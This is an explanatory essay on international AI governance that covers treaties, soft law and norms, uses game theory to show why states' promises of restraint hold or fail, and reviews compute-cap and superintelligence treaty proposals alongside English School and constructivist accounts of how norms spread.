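# Treaties and shared norms in international AI governance

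## What treaties and norms are, and why states might need them for AI

International AI governance is the body of agreements, shared expectations and institutions through which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. States can write their commitments into legally binding treaties or non-binding declarations. They can also rely on norms, which are shared expectations about how states ought to behave. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, begins its case for international action by pointing out that a handful of countries develop the most advanced systems and chips, but borders do little to contain access to many of the models. A government can regulate companies on its own soil but not those of a rival, and no world government exists to regulate them instead.

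Two events in one week of November 2026 show that this cooperation is still at an early stage. A conference on conventional weapons in Geneva ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The states agreed only to two more years of talks on a possible accord, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese written account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call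 for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

### The terms

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law once it is in force. Most treaties require ratification as well as signature. Ratification is a state's formal consent, which often follows a vote in its parliament, and many treaties take effect only when a set number of states have ratified. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, members without nuclear weapons commit not to acquire them. This commitment binds only the states that accept it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was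 leaving.

Soft law consists of written commitments, such as declarations and codes, that states endorse without taking on a legal duty. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, accepted principles on borders and human rights in a text they deliberately kept from being a treaty. A government that ignored the text broke no treaty, but the other signatories could still criticize it for going back on its commitment. Most international commitments on AI so far are soft law. Companies and civil society groups often help draft them, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) found that states still set the agenda, decide what the text contains and choose how to carry it out.

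A norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, written or not. No state with nuclear weapons has joined a treaty that bans all use of them, yet none has used one in war since August 1945, and most governments would regard a first use as an outrage as well as a danger. A treaty or soft law can also exist without a norm, when states sign a text that nobody expects them to follow. The Shenzhen understanding has no common text, so it is neither a treaty nor soft law. As a reported agreement between two leaders, it is at most the beginning of a norm.

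The political scientist Stephen Krasner gave the standard definition of an international "regime" in 1982: the principles, norms, rules and decision procedures around which states' expectations converge in one area of international relations. The word does not refer here to a country's rulers. In the world trade regime, the principle is the belief that open trade makes countries richer, and the central norm is that each member should treat the others alike. Specific rules include the ceiling that a country has accepted on a given tariff. The decision procedures are the negotiating rounds and the panels that hear disputes. Krasner added that altering the rules or procedures is a change within a regime, whereas abandoning its principles or norms changes the regime itself.

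The Carnegie Endowment expects AI to be governed by a "regime complex", meaning several overlapping institutions with none in charge of the rest. Climate policy already works this way, with a UN framework convention, a scientific panel, separate funds and smaller clubs of large emitters. The arrangement lets governments choose different partners for different problems and start without a treaty. Carnegie considers a treaty out of reach for many AI issues in the short and medium term, so it expects nonbinding agreements and norms to come first. The arrangement also creates gaps and duplication, and it allows a state that dislikes one forum to turn to another.

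Not every agreement in such a complex has to be multilateral. Natorski uses the political scientist John Ruggie's classic definition, under which multilateralism coordinates three or more states through general principles that set the right conduct for a class of actions, whoever the actor is. The Geneva talks meet this definition, but the Shenzhen understanding does not because it covers only two states.

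Verification means checking whether a state does what it promised. Under the 1987 treaty that abolished their intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. Enforcement means penalizing a state that breaks its promise. Since there is no world police force, the injured party usually must do this itself, sometimes with permission. In 2019, arbitrators at the World Trade Organization allowed the United States to take countermeasures worth up to $7.5 billion a year against the European Union over subsidies to the aircraft maker Airbus.

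Legal force, verification and enforcement are separate features of an international agreement, and an agreement can have one without the others. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a binding treaty but has no inspection system. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors unusually wide access, although the US government described it as a set of political commitments and not a treaty. When assessing an AI agreement, it therefore matters whether the agreement provides for verification and enforcement, as well as whether it is binding.

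### Why promises fail

Suppose two states, A and B, have each promised not to do something, and each must decide whether to keep its promise without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much each state values each outcome.

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A breaks the promise** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

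Game theorists label the four payoffs by letter. T, the temptation, is 5, and a state gets it by defecting, which means breaking an agreement for advantage while the other state keeps it. R, the reward when both states show restraint, is 3. P, the payoff when both break the agreement, is 1. S, the payoff for a state that keeps the agreement while the other breaks it, is 0. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters if the game is played once.

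If B keeps the promise, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. A therefore does better by breaking the promise whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, called the prisoner's dilemma, both break the promise and get 1, although each would have preferred the 3 from mutual restraint.

More trust would not help. If A thinks B will keep its promise with probability p, then keeping its own promise is worth 3p to A on average, and breaking it is worth 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is larger for every p from 0 to 1. A state would therefore do better by cheating even if it were certain of its partner's good faith, and solemn promises made beforehand do not change the payoffs.

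If the temptation falls from 5 to 2, a state that cheats a faithful partner gains less than it would from mutual restraint. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare. A now does best to keep the promise if B keeps it (3 against 2), but still does best to break it if B breaks it (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual breach are both stable, and which one the states reach depends on what they expect of each other.

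With these payoffs, restraint is still worth 3p to A, where p is the probability that B keeps its promise, while breaking the promise is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is the better choice once p exceeds one half. The threshold rises with the damage that a cheated state suffers. If S, the cheated state's payoff, is −4 instead of 0, as it might be where that state stands to lose a war, A needs to be more than five-sixths sure of B before restraint makes sense. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up breaking their promises because each fears that the other will.

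The two games call for different remedies. In the assurance game, good evidence about the other side's conduct may be enough, so verification can largely solve the problem without any penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs have to change first. A certain penalty of more than 2 for a state that cheats alone would be enough, since it brings the payoff for doing so below 3. Mutual breach looks the same from outside in both games, which makes it hard to advise a government on which remedy to use. Two states may be racing because each wants to win or because each is afraid to stop.

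A single play of the game also differs from real diplomacy, because governments deal with each other repeatedly, remember past conduct and care about more than one issue at a time. Much of the dispute over treaties and norms is about how much these facts change the result.

### What states might promise about AI

Natorski cites a survey by Maas and Villalobos that counted 47 proposals for international AI bodies, with tasks ranging from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment sorts this work into four functions: shared scientific knowledge, common norms and standards, wider access to the benefits, and collective security. Research and access mostly raise the question of who pays and who receives. The temptation to cheat matters more for the commitments discussed below, in which a state agrees to limit, disclose or standardise what it does.

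States might limit the training or release of advanced models. They could cap the computing power a developer may use to train one model, or hold back a finished model until it passes agreed tests. Of the possible commitments, this one comes closest to the prisoner's dilemma, because a state that keeps training while its rival waits gains a lead. American officials value that lead. In the interview where he described the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and four days earlier the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, The Straits Times reported.

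But the payoffs depend on what both governments believe about the technology. If both thought that a model trained without limits might escape everyone's control, they would value mutual restraint more than being first to build it, and they would be in an assurance game. Trump told reporters on his return from Asia that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His remarks hint at such a belief, but they are thin evidence, since he gave no details of the guardrails and a remark at a press briefing does not show what a government would give up.

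The type of game states face over human control of weapons depends on the weapon. Bessent's version of the understanding covers "major" military operations, and he insisted that it had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. That is plausible for a decision to start a war. Such a decision fits an assurance game, because a leader gains little by handing it to a machine, even if a rival has promised not to, and would do so mainly out of fear of an attack too fast for humans to answer.

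Battlefield drones are a harder case. A drone that picks its own targets can keep working after the enemy jams its radio link, so an army that keeps a human operator in charge of every strike may be at a disadvantage in combat. The International Committee of the Red Cross has for years urged states to keep humans in control of the use of force, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) recounts, while Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing such weapons. One would expect such resistance from states that see a prisoner's dilemma and think they would do well in the race.

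A less demanding commitment is for a state to warn others when an AI system causes serious harm or slips out of its operators' control. One precedent is the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which states adopted within months of the Chernobyl disaster. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the wider dialogue as a place for the two countries to notify each other of threats. Giving a warning usually takes little effort, and a state that expects warnings in return has good reason to give them, so this looks like an assurance game. The likeness weakens when the incident involves a secret or military system, because a state may be tempted to stay silent if a report would show a rival what the system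 can do and where its safeguards failed.

Testing standards, finally, are close to a pure coordination problem, which is related to the assurance game. States mainly need to make the same choice, as drivers need to keep to the same side of the road. Once most countries test models for dangerous abilities in one way, a country gains little by using another, but states may disagree over whose standard to adopt. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts the market-driven American approach to the internet with the rights-driven European and state-driven Chinese ones, and expects similar divisions over AI. Even if states agree on a test, a promise to publish bad results or withhold models that fail creates the same temptation to break the agreement as limits on release do.

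Scholars and officials disagree about what would lead states to accept mutual restraint and maintain it. Advocates of binding treaties hold that states will be tempted to cheat, and will resist only if inspectors can detect violations and the penalties outweigh the gains. Those who look to norms reply that states with shared expectations and some sense of common identity come to see breaking their commitments as something they do not do, an attitude that penalties cannot create. Sceptics think that states act according to power and interest, keeping the promises that suit them and dropping the others, whatever they have signed or profess to believe. Others argue that treaties and norms need each other, because states are likely to evade a treaty they do not believe in and to argue over what they promised if a norm is unwritten.

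## The case for treaties with inspection and penalties

The case for treaties can rest on states' self-interest. Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, made the classic version of it in *After Hegemony* (1984), and he accepted the sceptics' main assumption that states are rational and look after their own interests. The United States had sponsored the postwar arrangements for trade, money and oil when it dominated the world economy. By the 1970s its dominance was fading, and if cooperation depended on a dominant power, cooperation should have faded too. Keohane wanted to explain why much of it survived, which the sceptics' assumption seemed to rule out, and he thought the institutions themselves were part of the reason.

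Keohane began by separating cooperation from harmony. Under harmony, each state does as it likes and the result happens to suit the others. Cooperation starts from a conflict, which governments resolve by adjusting their policies to one another, usually after bargaining. Whether they reach a bargain depends partly on how hard bargaining is, and on this point Keohane drew on the economist Ronald Coase. Coase had argued that a factory owner and the neighbours who breathe the factory's smoke can settle their dispute themselves, as long as the law is clear about who is liable, both sides have good information and negotiating costs nothing. World politics meets none of these conditions. In Keohane's theory, states build regimes because regimes partly make up for the missing conditions.

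One obstacle to cooperation is that a government knows more about its own plans than its partners do. Keohane compared the partners to a used-car buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one and so offers little or walks away, which hurts honest sellers as well as buyers. Similarly, a government that really had stopped training a dangerous model would get nothing in return unless its rivals could tell. Regular reports and inspections make honest governments believable, so a self-interested state might want inspectors on its own soil.

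Regimes also make bargaining easier. Negotiators who meet under a standing agreement do not have to settle again who attends, what the terms mean or who hears complaints. And because the same governments keep meeting, often on several issues at once, a state that cheats on one rule can expect harder terms on the next. It also sets a precedent that others may use against it.

Scholars call this a functional theory because it explains institutions by what they do for their members. But the need for an institution does not guarantee that anyone will build it. Keohane's cases were also mostly economic dealings among rich market economies, nearly all of them American allies. Between military rivals such as the United States and China, inspection and penalties would have to replace some of the goodwill that existed among those allies.

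### What a treaty adds to a declaration

Declarations can also set up regular meetings and reports, but treaties tend to be more precise about what counts as a breach, because governments argue harder over words that will bind them. The Shenzhen understanding leaves open what counts as a breach, whereas the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite that cap as a precedent for numerical limits on AI training, since a number avoids disputes over vague wording.

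A numerical limit helps only if both sides can measure compliance. During the 1980s, American officials accused Moscow of exceeding the treaty's 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, based on disputed seismic readings. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure the explosions.

Ratification signals that a government intends to keep its word, because it would be unlikely to go through with the process otherwise. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and a president who planned to drop an agreement within a year would have little reason to use political capital to win those votes. Partners learn less from ratification in China, where the leadership controls the legislature.

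Treaties also lead countries to change their domestic law. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a 1998 act requiring American companies to comply with it. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act after the country ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. A later president cannot repeal such laws without Congress. Agencies have a similar effect, because their staff and legal duties carry over from one government to the next. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require every member to create or empower an agency that could penalise researchers for forbidden work. Most declarations create no such laws or agencies, so a new government can abandon them by ignoring them.

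### How quickly a breach must come to light

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state gets 5 for cheating a faithful partner (T), 3 for mutual restraint (R) and 1 for mutual breach (P). Suppose the two states play repeatedly with no fixed end, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction d, called the discount factor, of the same payoff today. The discount factor is close to 1 for a patient government that expects the relationship to last, and low for one that cares mostly about this year or expects the agreement to collapse. Suppose also that each state keeps its promise until it sees a breach, and never cooperates after that.

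Restraint is then worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). If the partner sees a breach at once and responds in the next round, cheating is worth 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The promise holds without either state becoming more generous, because a government that gives enough weight to the future loses more if cooperation ends than it gains by cheating once.

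Now suppose a breach stays hidden, so that the cheater collects 5 for k rounds before the partner responds. Cheating is worth 5(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) from the hidden rounds plus dᵏ/(1 − d) from all the rounds after them. Comparing the total with 3/(1 − d) gives the condition

dᵏ ≥ 0.5.

When k is 1, this is the same condition as before. When k is 4, d has to be at least about 0.84, and when k is 12, at least about 0.94. For a government with a discount factor of 0.8, restraint is worth 15. If inspectors take three rounds to expose a breach, cheating is worth about 14.8, so the government keeps its promise. If they take four, cheating is worth about 16.8, so it breaks its promise. With the same two governments and the same payoffs, an agreement can therefore hold or fail depending on how fast the inspectors work.

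Inspectors do not have to catch every breach. With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile for a government with discount factor d if each round of cheating has a probability q of exposure of at least (1 − d)/d. When d is 0.9, that is one chance in nine. This favours surprise inspections, which can deter cheating at many sites even though inspectors visit only a few.

Heavier penalties can make up for some delay in detection. If sanctions lower the cheater's payoff after exposure from 1 to −1, the 0.5 in the condition falls to one third, and deterring a breach that stays hidden for four rounds requires a discount factor of 0.76 instead of 0.84. But penalties also harm the states that impose them, and if punishment means that nobody ever cooperates again, one false alarm would destroy the agreement. Real treaties therefore usually provide for questions and consultation before a suspected breach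 is punished.

All of this assumes that others can still punish the cheater when they find out. If the secret programme has by then produced a lead that keeps the cheater's payoff at 3 or more, restraint is not the better choice at any discount factor below 1. This is called breakout, and it is the greatest difficulty for a treaty on advanced AI. Inspectors would have to find a forbidden project before it succeeded, so the time they have depends on how long the project takes.

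### What the proposals would require

The mildest of the main proposals would let AI development go ahead until an auditor objects. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls it a conditional AI safety treaty. It would apply to any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models, would choose and revise the threshold. Institutes or other public bodies would examine each model's inner workings during development, while accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. Cloud companies would report how much computing their customers use, and inspectors, perhaps from an international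 body, could visit data centres.

The proposal leaves penalties to each state, which would enforce the rules at home. It contains no sanction against a government that ignores an institute's finding and no rule for non-members, although Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty could not work without the United States and China. They favour attracting other countries with trade and a share in AI's benefits. They also discuss a scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues that would require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

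The conditional treaty is less precise than a test ban because it requires a state to act when an institute judges a risk unacceptable, and others can dispute that judgement. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also note that an institute may get deep access only to models built in its own country. China would then have to trust an American institute's judgement that an American company could continue, and the United States would have to trust a Chinese institute's judgement about a Chinese company. A government could cheat through a lenient audit, which a rival would find much harder to detect than a banned test explosion.

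Compute caps avoid that problem by forbidding training above a fixed amount of compute, whatever auditors think of the model. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium that draws on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the moratorium's threshold is 10²¹ FLOP, an international organisation would monitor and enforce it, and members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. The campaign group PauseAI proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times higher. The proposals differ so widely because nobody can say in advance how much compute produces a dangerous model.

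The reviews matter because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap left unchanged for four years would allow models that would have needed about 80 times as much computing when the treaty began. A clear number makes a breach easy to define, but governments would have to renegotiate it often or let a technical body change it.

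*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would rely less on punishment. Tamper-proof chips would not work beyond a set limit or without a valid licence. A global registry would track the chips, and sellers would have to know who their customers were. Auditors would check supply chains and records of computing use, and regulators could seize illicit chips or fine data centres. The trigger would again be a training threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP. The proposal also includes production quotas and export controls, which would be the obvious way to put pressure on a country that stayed out.

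A chip that cannot be used for a forbidden training run lowers the temptation, T, in the game, so the treaty depends less on quick detection. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready. The fines and seizures they propose would fall on companies and chip owners, and would do little against a government running its own secret project.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation which holds that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, would probably cause human extinction if built with present methods. MIRI published a preliminary version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, after members of Congress and others asked what legislation would help. The full draft by Scher and colleagues followed in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May,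 describes the same thresholds and fifteen articles. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) republished the report in July under its original title, and still concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

Members' main obligation under the draft is not to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory do so. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, as would modifying an existing one with more than 10²³. For new training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present and approve in writing, and either could refuse. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times the 10²⁴ limit. Members would also have to restrict research that makes training more efficient, because a cap on computing alone would soon lose its effect.

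Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspectors. The larger the exempt clusters, the less time there would be to detect a prohibited training run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 hidden chips would reach it in 12 days and 10,000 in just over a day. A run a hundred times larger than the cap would take 10,000 chips about four months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. So inspectors' main task is to find hidden chips before anyone uses them, since a training run might be over before a suspicion led to a visit.

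A new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring. A member that suspected cheating could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit for which the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled these visits on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Their draft partly compensates by giving both countries all the information the technical body collects and protecting their right to use satellites and other intelligence. Still, how quickly either country detected cheating by the other would depend heavily on its own intelligence agencies.

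The consensus rule weakens the penalties in the same way. A member accused of a breach would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. The council could then order closer monitoring, make a violator give up hardware or call for sanctions, but a violator that sat on the council could block any of these steps. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of work towards superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" without a prior vote, including cyberattacks and military strikes on the facilities involved. It would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was gone, and the council would review the action.

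Scher and colleagues point to the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. A threat by the United States or China to bomb the other's data centres would be much harder to believe. The legal argument is also doubtful. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and most governments would hesitate to extend it to a rival's training run.

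The rule for non-members is more convincing because it relies mainly on trade. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but could not sell them to outsiders unless the technical body made an exception. Outsiders could still rent computing power in monitored data centres. Very few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so the restriction on sales would give most countries a strong reason to join. It would do less to persuade the two leaders. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI.

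MIRI therefore suggests that the two governments work up to the treaty in stages. They would start with joint declarations and limited disclosure, then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of large training runs, and only after that agree to binding limits. The planned safety channel between Washington and Beijing resembles one of the early steps. Keohane's theory supports this approach, because governments that cooperate on small matters learn about each other, which makes later agreements easier to reach. But a staged approach takes time, and meanwhile more chips would spread and the sums at stake would grow.

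### The right to leave

Many arms control treaties allow a member to withdraw if the member itself decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. Critics conclude that such treaties bind states only for as long as they wish to be bound. US presidents need the Senate's consent to ratify a treaty, but have withdrawn from treaties without it. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Donald Trump from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019.

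In the repeated game, lawful withdrawal is a smaller danger than secret cheating. A state that gives notice and waits gets 3 per round until the notice expires. After that it gets 1 per round, because its partners have had time to prepare, and it never gets the 5 that makes cheating attractive. Withdrawing is therefore worse than staying in, unless the payoffs have changed. A right to leave may also make states willing to promise more. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that exit clauses work as insurance, and that governments accept deeper commitments when they know they can leave if circumstances change.

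This reasoning fails if a state can use its membership to prepare to leave, for example by importing chips and factories as a trusted member until it has enough. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this. Under their draft, the council could limit chip production and would have to approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

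A government that has decided to build superintelligence is unlikely to surrender the means of doing so, and its promise to cooperate during its final year in the treaty would be no more reliable than its original promise not to build. After North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the UN imposed sanctions in response to its first nuclear test in 2006, but they did not stop the programme. Scher and colleagues discuss stronger measures that they left out of their draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters. These would penalise withdrawal without the need for a military strike. But each government would first have to let its main rival install a switch that could disable much of its AI industry, which is a far greater concession than admitting inspectors.

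## The case for shared norms and a common identity

Treaty advocates have no good answer to a government that has decided to build superintelligence regardless of what it has signed. Scholars who focus on norms ask why a government would want to build it in the first place. The games described above have fixed payoffs, but a state's payoffs depend partly on how it sees other states and on what it thinks a state like itself should do. If those views changed, a government might find cheating less attractive even without inspections.

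Two groups of scholars have developed this idea. The English School began in the late 1950s, when a committee of British academics and diplomats started meeting to discuss the theory of international politics. Constructivists, who became influential in the 1980s and 1990s, study how states acquire their interests and identities by dealing with one another.

### Bull's society of states

Hedley Bull, the English School's best-known member, set out its central distinction in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). States form an international system when they have enough contact for each to take the others' behaviour into account. They form an international society when they also recognise some common interests and values, accept that common rules bind them and take part in common institutions. The Ottoman Empire, China and Japan traded and fought with European states long before either side saw the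 other as a member of the same society. By "anarchical" Bull meant only that states have no government above them. He thought they could still have order, as long as they put some limits on violence, usually kept their promises and mostly left each other's territory alone.

Bull named five institutions that sustain this order, by which he meant settled practices, not organisations like the United Nations. The balance of power stops any one state from dictating to the rest. International law states the rules, and diplomacy lets governments find out what others want and will accept. War counts as an institution because states have rules about who may fight and why, and have sometimes used it to enforce the law or restrain a state that was growing too strong. The fifth is management by the great powers, which keep their own quarrels under control and use their influence over smaller countries.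 Bull thought they could do this only while other states accepted that great powers had special rights and duties.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues relies on war, through its provision for military strikes, and on great-power management, through its American-Chinese council. On Bull's account, the treaty's text alone would not make either work. An air strike would enforce the rule only if other governments saw it as enforcement. If they saw it as an attack by a strong country on a weaker one, they would have less reason to respect the treaty afterwards.

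Bull reasoned the same way about treaties. A treaty binds its members because states already accept that they should keep their agreements, a rule that lawyers call *pacta sunt servanda*. No treaty could have created this rule, since states would have had no reason to regard that first treaty as binding. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties puts the rule in writing, but the United States accepts that its treaties bind it even though it never ratified the convention. A treaty therefore reflects a society that already exists. Bull thought that international law helped to maintain order by stating the rules and rallying support for them, but that customs or moral principles could in theory do the same. Governments with no common expectations about AI would gain little from signing a treaty on it.

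A follower of Keohane could reply that self-interest explains the rule just as well, because a state that breaks its word will struggle to find partners. Bull would have accepted much of this, since he knew that states obey rules out of fear, habit and calculation as well as conviction. But a government must decide what counts as a loss before it can calculate its interests, and members of a society of states may count a loss of standing that an outsider would ignore.

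### Thin rules or shared values

Members of the English School disagree about how much states have in common. Pluralists hold that countries with different religions and political systems can agree on little more than the rules of coexistence, such as respecting borders and protecting diplomats. Solidarists hold that states share deeper values, or could come to share them, and can act together against a state that breaks the law. Bull drew this distinction in a 1966 essay and leaned towards pluralism. He worried that states trying to enforce more than they agreed on would damage the rules they did share. In later lectures, he gave more weight to justice for individuals and poorer countries.

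A pluralist would expect governments to accept AI rules that protect them from each other and leave their domestic affairs alone, such as warning each other about accidents or promising not to let a machine start a war. A pluralist would not expect them to accept foreign inspectors with a veto over a country's training runs. A solidarist would look for agreement that building some systems is wrong anywhere, and for governments willing to punish a builder that had not directly harmed them.

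Superintelligence complicates the distinction. If every government believed that superintelligence could kill everyone, the wish to survive would alone justify intrusive inspection, and even a pluralist could expect states to accept it without sharing any view of human rights or good government. But if some governments saw an extinction risk and others saw mainly a commercial opportunity, the pluralist would advise them to settle for much less.

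Existing AI agreements fall mostly between these positions. Iskandar, Rasyida and Pradana (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in International Society*, sort them using three traditions that the English School drew from Hobbes, Grotius and Kant. They place the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, in the Grotian tradition, because states accepted them by consent and no central authority enforces them. Efforts to build global solidarity around human dignity belong to the Kantian tradition, but these too are largely voluntary. Iskandar and colleagues report that states comply unevenly with AI norms, and they regard the European Union's AI Act as a stronger Grotian model because it carries penalties. However, the EU has a common court and legislature, so the Act's success would be weak evidence about states that have neither. The study is also a review of literature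 and policy documents, so it can classify agreements but cannot establish whether a sense of society made any state comply.

Bull's theory also accounts poorly for companies. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017), a reassessment of his book forty years on, concludes that his treatment of cross-border dealings by non-state actors no longer holds. Private firms build most of the leading AI models. Governments that shared a norm against some kind of training would still have to get laboratories to follow it, and the people who make decisions there may have different loyalties.

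### How a norm spreads

The society Bull described took centuries to form. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the development of a single norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation.

Norms emerge because particular people, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, campaign for them. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, saw the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured doctors as spoils of war. Such campaigners usually act from empathy or principle, and they need an organisation to work through. AI already has norm entrepreneurs. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026), cites Pope Leo XIV, whose first encyclical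 warned that AI must not erode human dignity, above all in war. Amir thinks middle powers such as Australia could draft standards that the leading rivals are too distrustful to propose to each other.

If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. Finnemore and Sikkink found that this rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty countries, nearly all of which had faced strong pressure from women's movements at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, many without such pressure. The ban on anti-personnel landmines spread much faster. About 60 states supported it in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that no theory explains where the tipping point falls, so the one-third figure is a rule of thumb from a small number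 of campaigns.

States that join during a cascade often haven't been convinced by the original argument. Governments want other states to see them as legitimate, partly because their own citizens notice what foreigners think of them. They also want to belong, and leaders like to be well thought of. People stop debating the norm only in the last stage, when they take it for granted, as most now do with the immunity of medical staff in war. Professional training helps at this stage because it teaches people what to value as well as what to do. If AI engineers learned to regard an untested release much as doctors regard an untested drug, a norm against such releases could survive a change of government.

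Counting states is a poor guide to progress on AI. About 65 countries, a third of the UN's members, could renounce superintelligence without including one that was able to build it. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for this by giving extra weight to "critical" states, without which a norm cannot achieve its purpose. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they made landmines. The cascade happened even though the United States stayed out. Margarita Petrova argues that norms against landmines and cluster munitions spread partly because the United States, Russia and China opposed them.

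The landmine ban, however, did a great deal of good without those three powers, because every country that gave up its mines made its own fields safer. A ban on superintelligence would fail if one capable state ignored it, so a treaty adopted in defiance of the great powers would not achieve its aim. Campaigners against autonomous weapons are in a better position, because even a partial ban could reduce how many of these weapons are used.

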